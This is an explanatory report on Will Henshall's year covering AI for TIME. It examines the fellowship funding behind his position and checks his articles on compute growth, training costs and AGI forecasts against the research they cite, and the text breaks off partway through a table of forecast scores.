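# Will Henshall's TIME reporting on AI policy, compute and opinion about AI risk

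## Who Will Henshall is and what he wrote for TIME

Will Henshall is a former journalist who covered artificial intelligence (AI) for the American magazine TIME from June 2023 to June 2024. He now works for Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. He joined TIME about seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when governments were still drafting their first rules for such systems, and wrote more than sixty articles during his year there. His main articles on AI draw on measurements of how fast the computing power and money behind AI are growing, on forecasts and surveys of expert opinion, and on policy documents and interviews.

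Henshall worked in policy before he covered AI. He took a master's degree in chemistry at Oxford, and by the time he was studying public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School he had been an associate consultant at the management consultancy Bain & Company and a policy fellow at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change. The Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, published a biography of him from those years that lists research on regulation, the geopolitics of technological standards and the harms of digital platforms, as well as writing for the Boston Globe and the Fabian Society.

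He joined his current employer in July 2024. An earlier staff biography, Open Philanthropy's *Will Henshall*, lists him as a program associate for AI governance and policy. The current one, Coefficient Giving's *Will Henshall*, lists him as a senior program officer on the Short Timelines Special Projects team. In this field, a "timeline" is an estimate of when very capable AI will arrive, and a short timeline means it is expected soon. Claire Zabel leads the team. Her biography, Coefficient Giving's *Claire Zabel*, says the team finds and carries out new initiatives that she thinks will help most if transformative AI comes soon. Transformative AI means AI that would, if widely used, change the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

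### The articles

The earliest article on his author page, TIME's *Will Henshall*, dates from 23 June 2023. It covers a proposal by Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, that AI systems should be explainable, and how hard that is for a technology that experts struggle to understand. His latest dated article in TIME's topic listing, *Artificial Intelligence*, is a piece on Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, from 6 June 2024. He had therefore left TIME before the presidential election of November 2024, and his articles on Washington cover the Biden administration.

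Henshall wrote more than sixty articles for TIME in under twelve months, or over five a month. As one would expect at that pace, many are short news reports or explainers. In July 2023 he introduced readers to Claude 2, a chatbot from the AI company Anthropic, and xAI, Elon Musk's new company. When OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, that November, TIME ran Henshall's report on the departure and, three days later, his guide to Emmett Shear, the interim replacement. He also covered lawmaking in Washington, China's rules for AI, the European Union's AI Act and the United Nations' plans for an advisory body. Some pieces are about science done with AI, including two on the effort to read Roman scrolls buried by the eruption of Vesuvius.

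A fair number of Henshall's TIME articles have nothing to do with AI. In the summer of 2023 he compared weather apps and alternatives to Twitter, and reported experts' doubts about a claimed superconductor. Of the twenty articles that TIME lists between 5 February and 2 May 2024, six are not about AI, including one on how much to tip and one on how to photograph a solar eclipse with a phone. He was a junior reporter on a general magazine's technology desk, and the articles that people in AI policy still cite are a small part of his work there. The cited articles include his coverage of Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group that measures trends in AI, and a profile of its director, Jaime Sevilla.

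Henshall co-wrote a few articles, with Anna Gordon on China's part in the British AI Safety Summit of November 2023, with Simmone Shah on AI and dating, and with Billy Perrigo on the AI company employees who called in June 2024 for protection for whistleblowers.

### Compute, training runs and AGI

In August 2023 Henshall published "Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down", which traces progress to three inputs: compute, data and algorithms. These terms recur throughout his work. Data is the text, images or other material from which a model learns. Algorithmic progress means finding methods that reach the same result with less compute or data.

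Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI system, counted in operations, or single steps of arithmetic. A language model is essentially a very large collection of numbers called parameters. The model learns from data in a training run, before anyone uses it. A computer gives the model a stretch of text, has it predict what comes next, and compares the prediction with the actual text. It then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction, and repeats these steps until the data or the budget runs out.

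The arithmetic is easy to estimate. For each fragment of text, the prediction takes about two operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition), and working out the corrections takes about four more. A common rule of thumb for language models follows:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of text fragments

A model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 2 trillion fragments therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁴ (1.2 trillion trillion) operations. This excludes the computing needed to run the finished model. Because compute can be measured in units, researchers can chart it over decades and lawmakers can write a threshold into a rule. Neither is easy with a quality such as intelligence.

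Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system able to do any task that a human can. Unlike compute, which can be measured for each training run, AGI has no agreed test. Experts who give different dates for its arrival may therefore disagree about the technology or only about what counts as AGI.

### The TIME100 AI profiles

In September 2023 TIME published its first list of the hundred most influential people in AI, with a short profile of each. *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI* (Jacobs, 2023), by Sam Jacobs, the magazine's editor in chief, describes how its editors and reporters took recommendations from dozens of sources, cut hundreds of nominations down to a hundred and interviewed nearly everyone they chose. Naina Bajekal, then executive editor, led the project. Jacobs also wrote that the most important thing to understand about AI was how fast it was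 growing, and he referred readers to Henshall's article on this from the month before.

Henshall wrote or co-wrote at least five of the profiles in TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2023* (2023). He was the sole writer of the profiles of Lila Ibrahim, chief operating officer of Google DeepMind; Greg Brockman, co-founder and president of OpenAI; Daniel Gross, an entrepreneur and investor; and Andrew Hopkins, founder of Exscientia, a company that uses AI to design drugs. He and Perrigo co-wrote the profile of Dario and Daniela Amodei, the siblings who run Anthropic. Three of the five are about leaders of companies that were then, and still are, at the front of the field.

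Colleagues wrote most of the entries on the more famous people. Perrigo wrote about Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Andrew R. Chow wrote about Musk. A few entries, such as the one on the computer scientist Andrew Ng, are credited only to "TIME Staff", so there is no basis for attributing them to Henshall.

### The Tarbell Fellowship

Henshall's title at TIME was "editorial fellow" throughout his year there. At least some of the magazine's fellows in that period came from the Tarbell Fellowship, an outside programme that pays early-career journalists to work in established newsrooms.

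According to *Tarbell Fellowship 2024*, the call for Tarbell's second cohort, fellows first take an eight-week online course, at about ten hours a week, on how AI works and how governments might regulate it. They then attend a two-week journalism summit in Oxford. After that, they spend nine months at a newsroom, which Tarbell helps to find, on a stipend of $35,000 to $50,000 depending on where they live and their circumstances. For placements starting in September 2026, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism (2025), in *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, offered $60,000 to $80,000, and up to $110,000 for people with five or more years' experience.

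Tarbell reported the results of its first cohort, from 2023, in a grant application on Manifund, a website where projects seek funding. It had chosen five full-time fellows from more than 950 candidates and placed three of them at TIME. Tarbell wrote that "Anna" had a job at TIME, and that "Will" had received philanthropic funding for his journalism and would cover risks from AI. It did not give Will's surname or name his funder. The first name, subject and period all fit Henshall, but they don't confirm that he is the Will mentioned, and his own biographies mention only TIME.

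The fellowship's funding is better documented. Open Philanthropy was a large donor from the first year. It recommended a grant to Training for Good, which ran the programme at the time, and first announced the sum as $575,000. Good Ventures' *Training for Good* (2023) dates the award to September 2023 and now gives the sum as $999,000, after a revision in February 2025. The grant was for general support and to let "a current fellow", whom neither funder identifies, stay on for longer.

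Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists the other donors by year. For 2023, it lists the EA Infrastructure Fund and the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation. The Shiller foundation gave again in 2024, when the new donors included the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Future of Life Institute, ACX Grants and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Several of these donors belong to or grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Many of its members regard advanced AI as a threat to human survival.

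Open Philanthropy, which hired Henshall in July 2024, had paid for a fellowship that had three fellows at TIME in 2023, while he was reporting there. Bajekal made a similar move and was Coefficient Giving's director of communications by December 2025. These funding and employment ties are not evidence that anyone shaped a particular article, and an article's accuracy depends on its sources.

### The dispute over who pays

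The argument about Tarbell's money broke out in late 2025, well after Henshall had left journalism. NBC News had reported that OpenAI was sending legal threats to nonprofits that criticised it. The reporter was a Tarbell fellow, and one of Tarbell's donors, the Future of Life Institute, appeared in the story. Tani (2025) revealed in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that OpenAI had complained privately to NBC. NBC quietly added a disclosure.

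The Washington Examiner made a broader charge in *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. It reviewed the 2025 fellows' published work and found AI safety and regulation among the most frequent topics, along with stories on self-harm, deepfakes and models that mislead their users. It acknowledged that some fellows also wrote about benefits. Its complaint was partly about scale, because a newsroom that is laying off staff can still take on a reporter whose salary someone else pays, so the donors' concerns get coverage that the outlet might not have funded itself. The programme had grown from seven fellows in 2024 to sixteen in 2025.

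Tarbell and its partners answered that donors have no say in the work. Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's director, told Tani that the organisation "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles" and that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings. People familiar with the placements at Bloomberg, NBC and the publisher of The Verge said that fellows work under the newsroom's own editors. Bajekal said that Coefficient Giving had no involvement in coverage decisions. Tani himself thought that fellows had produced real scoops, some of them critical of Anthropic, which is the company closest to the safety camp. He still advised editors to "think twice" about reporters on the payroll of a group with a point of view. (His own outlet, Semafor, had briefly taken a Tarbell fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work.)

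The reply works well against the accusation that donors dictate stories, for which neither Tani nor the Examiner offers any evidence, but less well against a worry about who gets chosen. Tarbell's website, quoted by the Washington Examiner, says fellows are chosen for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". Yet *Tarbell Fellowship 2025*, the call for that year's cohort, described ideal applicants as people "concerned about the potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence", and the call a year earlier expressed the hope that fellows would "focus the collective conversation on the most important risks from AI". A programme that recruits people with these concerns can shape coverage without telling them what to write. However, the Examiner's count proves little by itself, since it reports no comparison with what other AI reporters at the same outlets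 were covering, and safety and regulation were major news in 2025 regardless of who paid reporters' salaries.

Much of this may not apply to 2023. Neither Tani nor the Examiner mentions Henshall. The first cohort was also less focused on AI than later ones. Tarbell wrote on Manifund that one fellow planned a career in global development, another planned one in nuclear policy, and a third was writing about intimate partner violence, and that the programme limited itself to AI only from 2024. The Future of Life Institute, the donor at the centre of OpenAI's complaint, also became involved later. The Examiner found no gift to Tarbell in the institute's tax filings up to the end of 2023, and the $150,000 grant in Future of Life Institute's *Tarbell* (2025) went to a separate scheme for established journalists.

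TIME's disclosure practice can fairly be questioned. When it published the TIME100 AI list, the magazine told readers that its owners, Marc and Lynne Benioff, had invested in AI companies. TIME's author page for Tharin Pillay, a later fellow, lists the Tarbell Fellowship as his support. Henshall's author page has only "editorial fellow" and a line about his beat. If he was a Tarbell fellow, its readers would not have learned who was paying him.

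## What he reported about computing power, data and cost

Nearly all the numbers in Henshall's articles on the growth of AI come from published research, much of it by Epoch AI, so anyone can check them regardless of who paid his salary. In *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down*, Henshall (2023) wrote that AI improves predictably as developers use more compute, more data and better algorithms, and he disputed the idea that technological progress depends on unpredictable flashes of insight. He reported that experts expected these trends to continue, and AI to keep improving very quickly, for at least the next few years.

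### Compute

More compute lets a developer train a model on more examples. It also lets the developer use more parameters, so the model can represent the relationships in its data in finer detail. The rule of thumb for training compute multiplies the number of examples by the number of parameters.

Henshall showed the growth with two systems. The Perceptron Mark I, from 1957, had 1,000 artificial neurons and learned to tell whether a card had a mark on its left or right side. Its training took about 700,000 operations. GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023, took an estimated 21 septillion, or 2.1 × 10²⁵. The number of doublings between them is

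log₂(2.1 × 10²⁵ ÷ 7 × 10⁵) = log₂(3 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 65

That makes 65 doublings in 66 years. (Henshall first gave the gap as more than 70 years, which TIME later corrected.)

Training compute doubled about once a year on average, but the pace increased sharply around 2010. According to Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025), which uses Epoch AI's figures, it doubled roughly every two years from 1950 to 2010 and has doubled roughly every six months since. At those rates, there were about 26 doublings between 1957 and 2010 and another 26 by 2023. The total is about 52 rather than 65 because both rates are rounded and describe a trend through many models, while GPT-4 was one of the largest of its day.

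Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, explained the change to Henshall. Compute had long been getting cheaper as the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. But researchers cared more about inventing new techniques than about using all the compute they could afford. Around 2010 they realised that bigger models did not bring the diminishing returns most of them had expected, and developers began to spend heavily. Sevilla thought this would continue until extra compute improved performance too little to be worth the money. After that, the amount of compute used would grow only as fast as compute got cheaper. Henshall gave no date for this slowdown.

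### Data

More training text gives a language model more examples of, for instance, "run" following "home", which helps it learn when the two words belong together. Henshall wrote that the Perceptron learned from six data points and LLaMA, a language model that Meta released in 2023, from "around one billion", more than 160 million times as many.

The LLaMA figure is too low by a factor of at least a thousand. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, report that the two smaller versions were trained on 1 trillion tokens and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion. A token is a word or piece of a word, and Our World in Data (2026) says that Epoch AI typically counts each one as a data point for models of this kind. Meta's 2,048 chips processed about 780,000 tokens a second when training the largest version, so a billion tokens would have taken about 21 minutes, whereas the full run took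 about 21 days. Henshall's breakdown of the sources, with 67% from the web archive Common Crawl and 4.5% each from GitHub and Wikipedia, matches Meta's paper. His mistake doesn't weaken his argument, because it makes the growth in data look far smaller than it was. TIME has never corrected it.

Henshall also reported that a shortage of data could threaten this growth. Datasets were growing faster than people were writing new text, and researchers at Epoch AI predicted that developers would run out of high-quality language data by 2026. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) made this prediction by comparing the projected growth of datasets with an estimate of all the text available, though its median dates fell in 2024. The researchers called their assumptions, which allowed for no major improvement in how efficiently models use data, unrealistic. They estimated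 only about a 20% chance that a shortage would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040.

Henshall left out the 20% figure, but he quoted people who doubted that data would be a problem. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said the data situation was "still quite good". Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought there was perhaps a 10% chance that a shortage would interrupt scaling. Sevilla, a co-author of the forecast, expected developers to find a way around a shortage, for example by using lower-quality text.

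Villalobos, Ho and colleagues revised the 2026 date within a year. *Will we run out of data?* (June 2024) raised their estimate of the usable stock from about 10 trillion tokens to about 300 trillion. They now expected developers to exhaust it around 2028, with an 80% chance of this happening between 2026 and 2032. Other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages can train a model better than collections of books and papers, which raised the estimate about fivefold. They had also found that a model can train on the same text several times without much loss, which raised it another two to five times.

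The new date depends on how much text developers use for a model of a given size. They often train a smaller model on more text than would be ideal for the training budget, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that the stock of text would last until 2027 if developers used five times the ideal ratio of text to model size, and only until 2025 if they used a hundred times that ratio. After that, developers could still make progress by training larger models on the same text, though the gains would eventually level off.

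### Algorithms

Henshall's third input was better algorithms. He quoted Epoch AI's finding that they contribute the equivalent of a doubling of compute budgets every nine months. Readers would naturally assume that this applied to language models, because the article had just discussed GPT-4 and LLaMA.

Henshall's figure for the rate of algorithmic progress comes from Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, which analysed about a hundred computer vision models on ImageNet, a well-known test of sorting pictures into categories. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval for the doubling time of 4 to 25 months, or a gain of 1.4-fold to eightfold a year. Henshall mentioned neither the interval nor the restriction to images. His statement that more than three quarters of algorithmic progress had gone into saving compute comes from the same paper and also applies only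 to image models.

The number turned out to be a reasonable guess for language as well. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives a doubling every 5 to 14 months. More recent work has made the subject less certain. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI newsletter essay, collects estimates whose error bars range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its author's best guess is about tenfold, and he suspects that most of the gain comes from better data, including text that other models have generated.

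He also thinks that some innovations save more compute in larger training runs. In one experiment the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this holds for the much larger runs of real models, Henshall's inputs are not really separate, since some of what he called algorithms is data and some of it helps only because compute has grown.

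### How Epoch AI built its database

Henshall (2024) explained where these figures come from in *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI*, a profile he wrote shortly before leaving TIME. By his account, Sevilla began a doctorate in Aberdeen in 2020 and was surprised that nobody was systematically tracking trends in machine learning. He and Pablo Villalobos spent their spare time going through hundreds of papers and recording how much compute and data each significant model had used. Sevilla then paused his doctorate and called for volunteers. The group published its findings in early 2022, raised money from philanthropic donors and founded Epoch in April of that year. Epoch had 13 employees by June 2024. Its database now covers more than 3,700 models, according to Our World in Data.

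Henshall's examples of where Epoch's work had been used included a Dutch government policy paper on generative AI and a report on AI safety commissioned by the British government. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, told him that Epoch's database had been invaluable to officials writing compute thresholds into rules, and that no other was as exhaustive and rigorous. Henshall disclosed that Heim had been part of Epoch's founding group and was still affiliated with the organization. The profile includes no outside critic of Epoch's methods.

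TIME made two corrections to the profile the next day. The minor one was that Sevilla had paused his doctorate before the first findings came out, not after. The more important one was to the earliest date anyone at Epoch AI personally predicted for transformative AI, which Henshall had written was a year away when it was a decade away. This was a bad mistake in an article about making such predictions more rigorous.

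Epoch AI supplied the central figures for all of Henshall's main articles on these trends. It was probably the best source available, but he rarely compared its numbers with anyone else's, so when it revised a forecast, his article contained only the outdated one.

### The cost of a training run

In the same week as the profile, Henshall covered a new study of what all this compute costs. TIME's *The Billion-Dollar Price Tag of Building AI* reports the work of Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, three of whom were at Epoch AI and two at Stanford. (Henshall had placed all five at Epoch, another error that TIME corrected.)

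A company still has its chips when a training run ends, so their purchase price overstates the cost of the run. Cottier and colleagues therefore counted only the value the hardware lost during the run, plus the cost of electricity. They started from the price of the chips, servers and networking equipment, and assumed that these lose about 28% of their value a year as better hardware comes out. They used this rate to estimate what the equipment was worth when training began, based on the time since its release, and how much more value it lost during training.

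For example, if a company uses $800 million of newly released hardware for three months, the run is charged a little over $60 million. If the same hardware had been on the market for two years, the charge would be about $33 million. For GPT-4, the researchers estimated $800 million to buy the hardware and $40 million for the final run, including electricity. Henshall had earlier quoted Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying that GPT-4 cost over $100 million. The figures are compatible because the $40 million excludes staff and the experiments and failed attempts before the final run.

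The researchers applied this method to 45 models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023, each of which was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. Costs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. The doubling time is

12 months × ln 2 ÷ ln 2.4 ≈ 9.5 months

which Henshall gave as nine. The trend is more reliable than any single price. When the researchers used cloud rental prices instead, the costs came out about twice as high on average, but the growth rate was almost the same, at 2.6 times a year. They thought their estimates for individual models could be out by a factor of three or four, and by more for models trained on Google's own chips.

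The study also supports what Sevilla had told Henshall the year before about why compute was growing. The researchers assumed that hardware performance per dollar improves by a factor of about 1.38 a year. With spending growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, compute would grow by a factor of about 3.3, which is most of the fourfold annual growth implied by a doubling every six months.

Staff pay made up between 29% and 49% of the total development cost of the four models that the researchers examined in detail (GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B, Meta's replication of GPT-3). Henshall reported this range and explained that the researchers calculated it by multiplying the number of co-authors by typical pay and time spent. He did not mention how much guesswork this involved. For three of the models, the researchers assumed that each contributor had spent between 5% and 80% of a full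 working week on the project. The 29% to 49% range also counts company shares as pay. Without them, it falls to between 22% and 33%.

Ben Cottier, who led the study, told Henshall that billion-dollar training runs were coming "by 2027, maybe sooner". If costs grew 2.4 times a year, they would take about 3.7 years to rise from $40 million to $1 billion. Counting from GPT-4's release in early 2023, that would be late 2026, or late 2027 at the slow end of the confidence interval. Henshall noted that company plans were ahead of the trend, since Amodei expected models due later in 2024 to cost around $1 billion to develop. He also listed what might break the trend, including shortages of electricity or data and investors deciding that larger models were not worth the price.

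Investors have not decided that so far. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion from July to September 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. That total covers experiments and running models for customers as well as training, so it does not show what any single run cost. It does make a billion-dollar run look affordable, since Anthropic was spending that much about every nine days.

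### Whether progress slowed

The prediction in Henshall's 2023 headline was most seriously challenged in November 2024, five months after he left TIME, when news outlets reported that leading companies were getting diminishing returns from larger models and that an unreleased OpenAI model called Orion had disappointed in internal tests. *Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?* (Booth, 2024) set out the arguments in TIME. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the industry's faith in scale, said that AI had "hit a wall". Sutskever, whom Henshall had quoted as unworried about data, now thought that the gains from bigger models had levelled off. Amodei replied that people had announced the end of scaling at every stage. Booth pointed out that Amodei and Sutskever both had an interest in the answer, because Anthropic had staked its future on scaling and Sutskever's new company had less compute than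 its rivals.

Sevilla replied that it was too early to expect another jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. GPT-4 had used about 100 times the compute of GPT-3 and came out 33 months after it, but only 19 months had passed since GPT-4. Another hundredfold increase would need up to a million chips, and the largest known cluster had 100,000. The long-run trend supports him. Compute had been doubling every six months, a rate at which a hundredfold increase takes about 40 months, so a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute was not due until the middle of 2026. The evidence in late 2024 that scaling had stopped working was therefore weak, since nobody had yet built a model large enough to test it.

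Progress has since sped up, at least on the tests that Epoch AI follows. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares four measures of capability and finds strong evidence of acceleration in three: an index that combines many tests, the length of task that a model can complete half the time, and a set of mathematics tests. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts at a programming problem and no outside tools, showed no change of pace. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174 on the combined index, above even the faster trend. These measures lean towards mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers have concentrated their training. Also in November, Epoch AI gave six leading models some of its staff's work, and none met the standard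 it expects of an employee, according to its *Our latest work*.

Henshall was right that progress would not slow in the next few years, but his reasons have held up less well. The supply of compute has kept growing, as he expected. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. But it was growing about sixfold a year in 2023, when Henshall was writing, and much of the new capacity goes to running models, not training them. The newsletter essay on algorithmic progress notes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to reconcile with an account in which ever larger training runs are the main source of progress.

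Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024. On the measures that sped up, such models have improved two to three times as fast as others. Developers made several changes around the same time, including more training by trial and error on problems with checkable answers and more compute for each reply, and Epoch AI can't say how much each contributed. Henshall described better algorithms as a way of getting the same result from less compute, which doesn't fully cover reasoning models, because they get better results partly by using more compute after training. Sevilla told Booth that this was "something we already knew was possible", and pointed to a report that Epoch had published in July 2023. Henshall's article, published in early August 2023, does not mention the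 idea.

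## What he reported about forecasts and public opinion

Henshall (2024), in *When Might AI Outsmart Us?*, compared three estimates of when AI might be able to do any work a person can. A model by Epoch AI gave a 50% chance by 2033, a survey of AI researchers pointed to 2047, and a panel of people with excellent forecasting records pointed to about 2070.

Henshall opened with a reason to doubt AI forecasts, Herbert Simon's 1960 prediction that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Simon later won both the Nobel Prize in economics and the Turing Award in computer science. By 2023 leaders of AI companies were making similar predictions. Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50%. Amodei expected "human-level" AI in two or three years, and Altman thought AGI possible in four or five.

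### The scaling hypothesis

Henshall traced this confidence to the scaling hypothesis, the idea that training models with ever more compute and data will lead to AGI, even if it also takes a few small technical advances. Its main support comes from scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. The formulas relate a model's size and amount of training data to how well it predicts missing text.

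The hypothesis goes further than the scaling laws, which predict how much error a larger model will make when predicting text, but not what the model will be able to do. Henshall illustrated the difference with Russell Crowe, who played the mathematician John Nash in a film. A better performance would not have made Crowe better at mathematics. Researchers at Epoch AI replied that the analogy was wrong about language models, which they think learn to reason as they get larger. Others said at the time that it was unclear whether the models reasoned at all.

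In 1997 the computer scientist Hans Moravec predicted that cheap hardware would match the brain's computing power in the 2020s. Henshall pointed out that estimates for the brain run from one trillion operations a second to more than a quintillion. A $10,000 Nvidia A100 chip performs about 20 trillion, which is 20 times the low estimate but only 1/50,000 of the high one. Moravec also ignored that training a model takes far more compute than running it.

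### Epoch AI's model

Epoch AI's model uses the Direct Approach, a method that doesn't rely on the brain and that Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) proposed in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*. The method considers a hypothetical judge who reads a text and has to decide whether a scientist or an AI model wrote it. The better the AI model, the more text the judge needs. If the judge still can't tell after a whole scientific paper, the method treats the AI model as able to do the scientist's work.

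A scaling law turns this test into an amount of compute. The one that Epoch AI uses has the form

L = E + A ÷ N^0.34 + B ÷ D^0.28

where L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, N is its number of parameters and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A and B are constants fitted to experiments. E is the error that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because nobody can fully predict text. The excess error, L − E, also measures how much evidence an average token gives a perfectly rational judge. A judge who starts at even odds and wants to be 90% sure therefore needs roughly

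tokens ≈ ln 9 ÷ (L − E)

A typical scientific paper has about 5,600 tokens. Epoch AI assumes that a human judge needs about 53 times as much text as a perfectly rational one, so a model that fools a person for a whole paper has to fool the rational judge for only about 105 tokens. That requires an excess error of about 0.02.

The answer is extremely sensitive to these assumptions. With exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, doubling the length of text that has to pass takes about 90 times as much compute. The figure of 53 comes from a poll of Epoch AI's staff, who describe it as perhaps the most subjective number in the model. Going from the low end of their range, about 10, to the high end, about 290, multiplies the compute requirement by billions before later adjustments. When Convergence Analysis, a research group, tried other plausible values in 2024, the median date moved a few decades later.

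The model projects training spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress, then finds the year when they would provide enough compute for transformative AI. It repeats this many times with different random values. Henshall reported that the model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2033. Epoch AI's page now gives a median of 2029, although its list of updates shows no change to the assumptions since his article appeared.

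The compute requirement is meant as an upper limit, since AI might transform science without perfectly imitating scientists. Even so, Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, told Henshall that its researchers tended to expect slower progress than the model suggests. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, for example, gives a 47% chance of transformative AI before 2043. Henshall was right to include Besiroglu's caution, because the model's 2033 date is an extrapolation and not what its builders believed.

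### The survey of AI researchers

The second date came from a survey by AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI. In October 2023, the project wrote to about 18,500 people who had published at six leading AI venues, offering $50 for taking part, and 2,778 (15%) responded (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Henshall's article does not mention that Open Philanthropy, which later employed him, paid for the survey.

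The researchers estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each person gave three pairs of dates and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which gave a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047. A year earlier, the dates were 2029 and 2060. Henshall first correctly described the 2047 result as an average but later attributed it to "the median expert", which is a different statistic.

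The 2047 date combines answers to two versions of the question, and the wording had a large effect. Answers from the half of respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years put the 50% date 17 years away, while answers from the half who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate.

A separate group of 774 respondents estimated when machines could do every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. Their 50% date was 2116, 69 years later than the date for tasks. This is very odd, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The gap was 77 years in the 2016 survey and 104 in the 2022 one.

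Grace and colleagues can't explain why the forecasts for occupations were later than those for tasks. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people answering about occupations had first considered specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem harder. They may also have been thinking about when employers would adopt the machines, although the question told them not to. Henshall left out the 2116 date, which is in the paper's abstract.

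### The superforecasters

Henshall then gave evidence that experts are poor forecasters. The social scientist Philip Tetlock collected 82,361 forecasts from 284 experts between 1984 and 2003, on questions such as whether Mikhail Gorbachev would be ousted in a coup. The experts often did no better than chance, and the more famous ones tended to do worse. In a later competition run by a US intelligence agency, Tetlock's team identified "superforecasters", people whose predictions were consistently more accurate than average.

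Between June and October 2022, Tetlock's Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity. In it, 31 superforecasters estimated when Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI exists. Their median forecasts were a 1% chance by 2030, 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, warned Henshall that superforecasters had shown their accuracy only on questions up to about two years ahead.

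### Whether the dates can be compared

Henshall presented the three results together under the heading "Who's right?" and mostly treated them as estimates of when AGI will arrive. But the results concern different events, and the forecasters did not all have the same information.

| Source | Event | Date of forecast | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's model | AI that could change the world as much as the industrial revolution | 2023 | 2033 |
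| Grace and colleagues, tasks | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | October 2023 | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, occupations | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | October 2023 | 2116 |
| Superforecasters | Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | June to October 2022 | about 2070 |

The omission of 2116 matters most. Henshall's article moves from a bullish model to more cautious experts, then to superforecasters who are "less bullish still". If he had used the question about occupations, the AI researchers would have been the most sceptical group by more than forty years. Neither date is a better measure of what AI researchers think. Readers who saw both would have learned that the researchers' opinions on the subject are unstable, which is a more important finding than the 2047 date.

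Part of the gap between the researchers and the superforecasters also comes from timing. The superforecasters finished in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Henshall gave the tournament's dates but compared its result with a survey from a year later, after the researchers had brought their estimate forward by thirteen years. The researchers' 2022 estimate was 2060, only ten years before the superforecasters' date.

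Some disagreement remains, though. Subject specialists in the tournament also answered the Bostrom question in the same months. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the specialists gave a 9% chance by 2030, against the superforecasters' 1%.

Epoch AI's date is hard to compare with either because its test concerns scientific writing, while "every task" includes physical work. The researchers thought it would take 17 years before a machine could wire a new house, so someone could accept both 2033 for transformative AI and 2047 for high-level machine intelligence without contradiction.

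Katja Grace, who led the survey, told Henshall that informed people's forecasts differ because they disagree about whether current methods are enough, how far away AGI is, and what might get in the way, such as a shortage of data. She also saw an underlying difference in how much people expect the world to change at all. Henshall reported that one in ten of the researchers surveyed thought AGI was as likely as not by 2030, while 18% didn't expect it until after 2100.

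### How the forecasts have fared

The Forecasting Research Institute has since scored the 38 tournament questions with known answers. Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual result.

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
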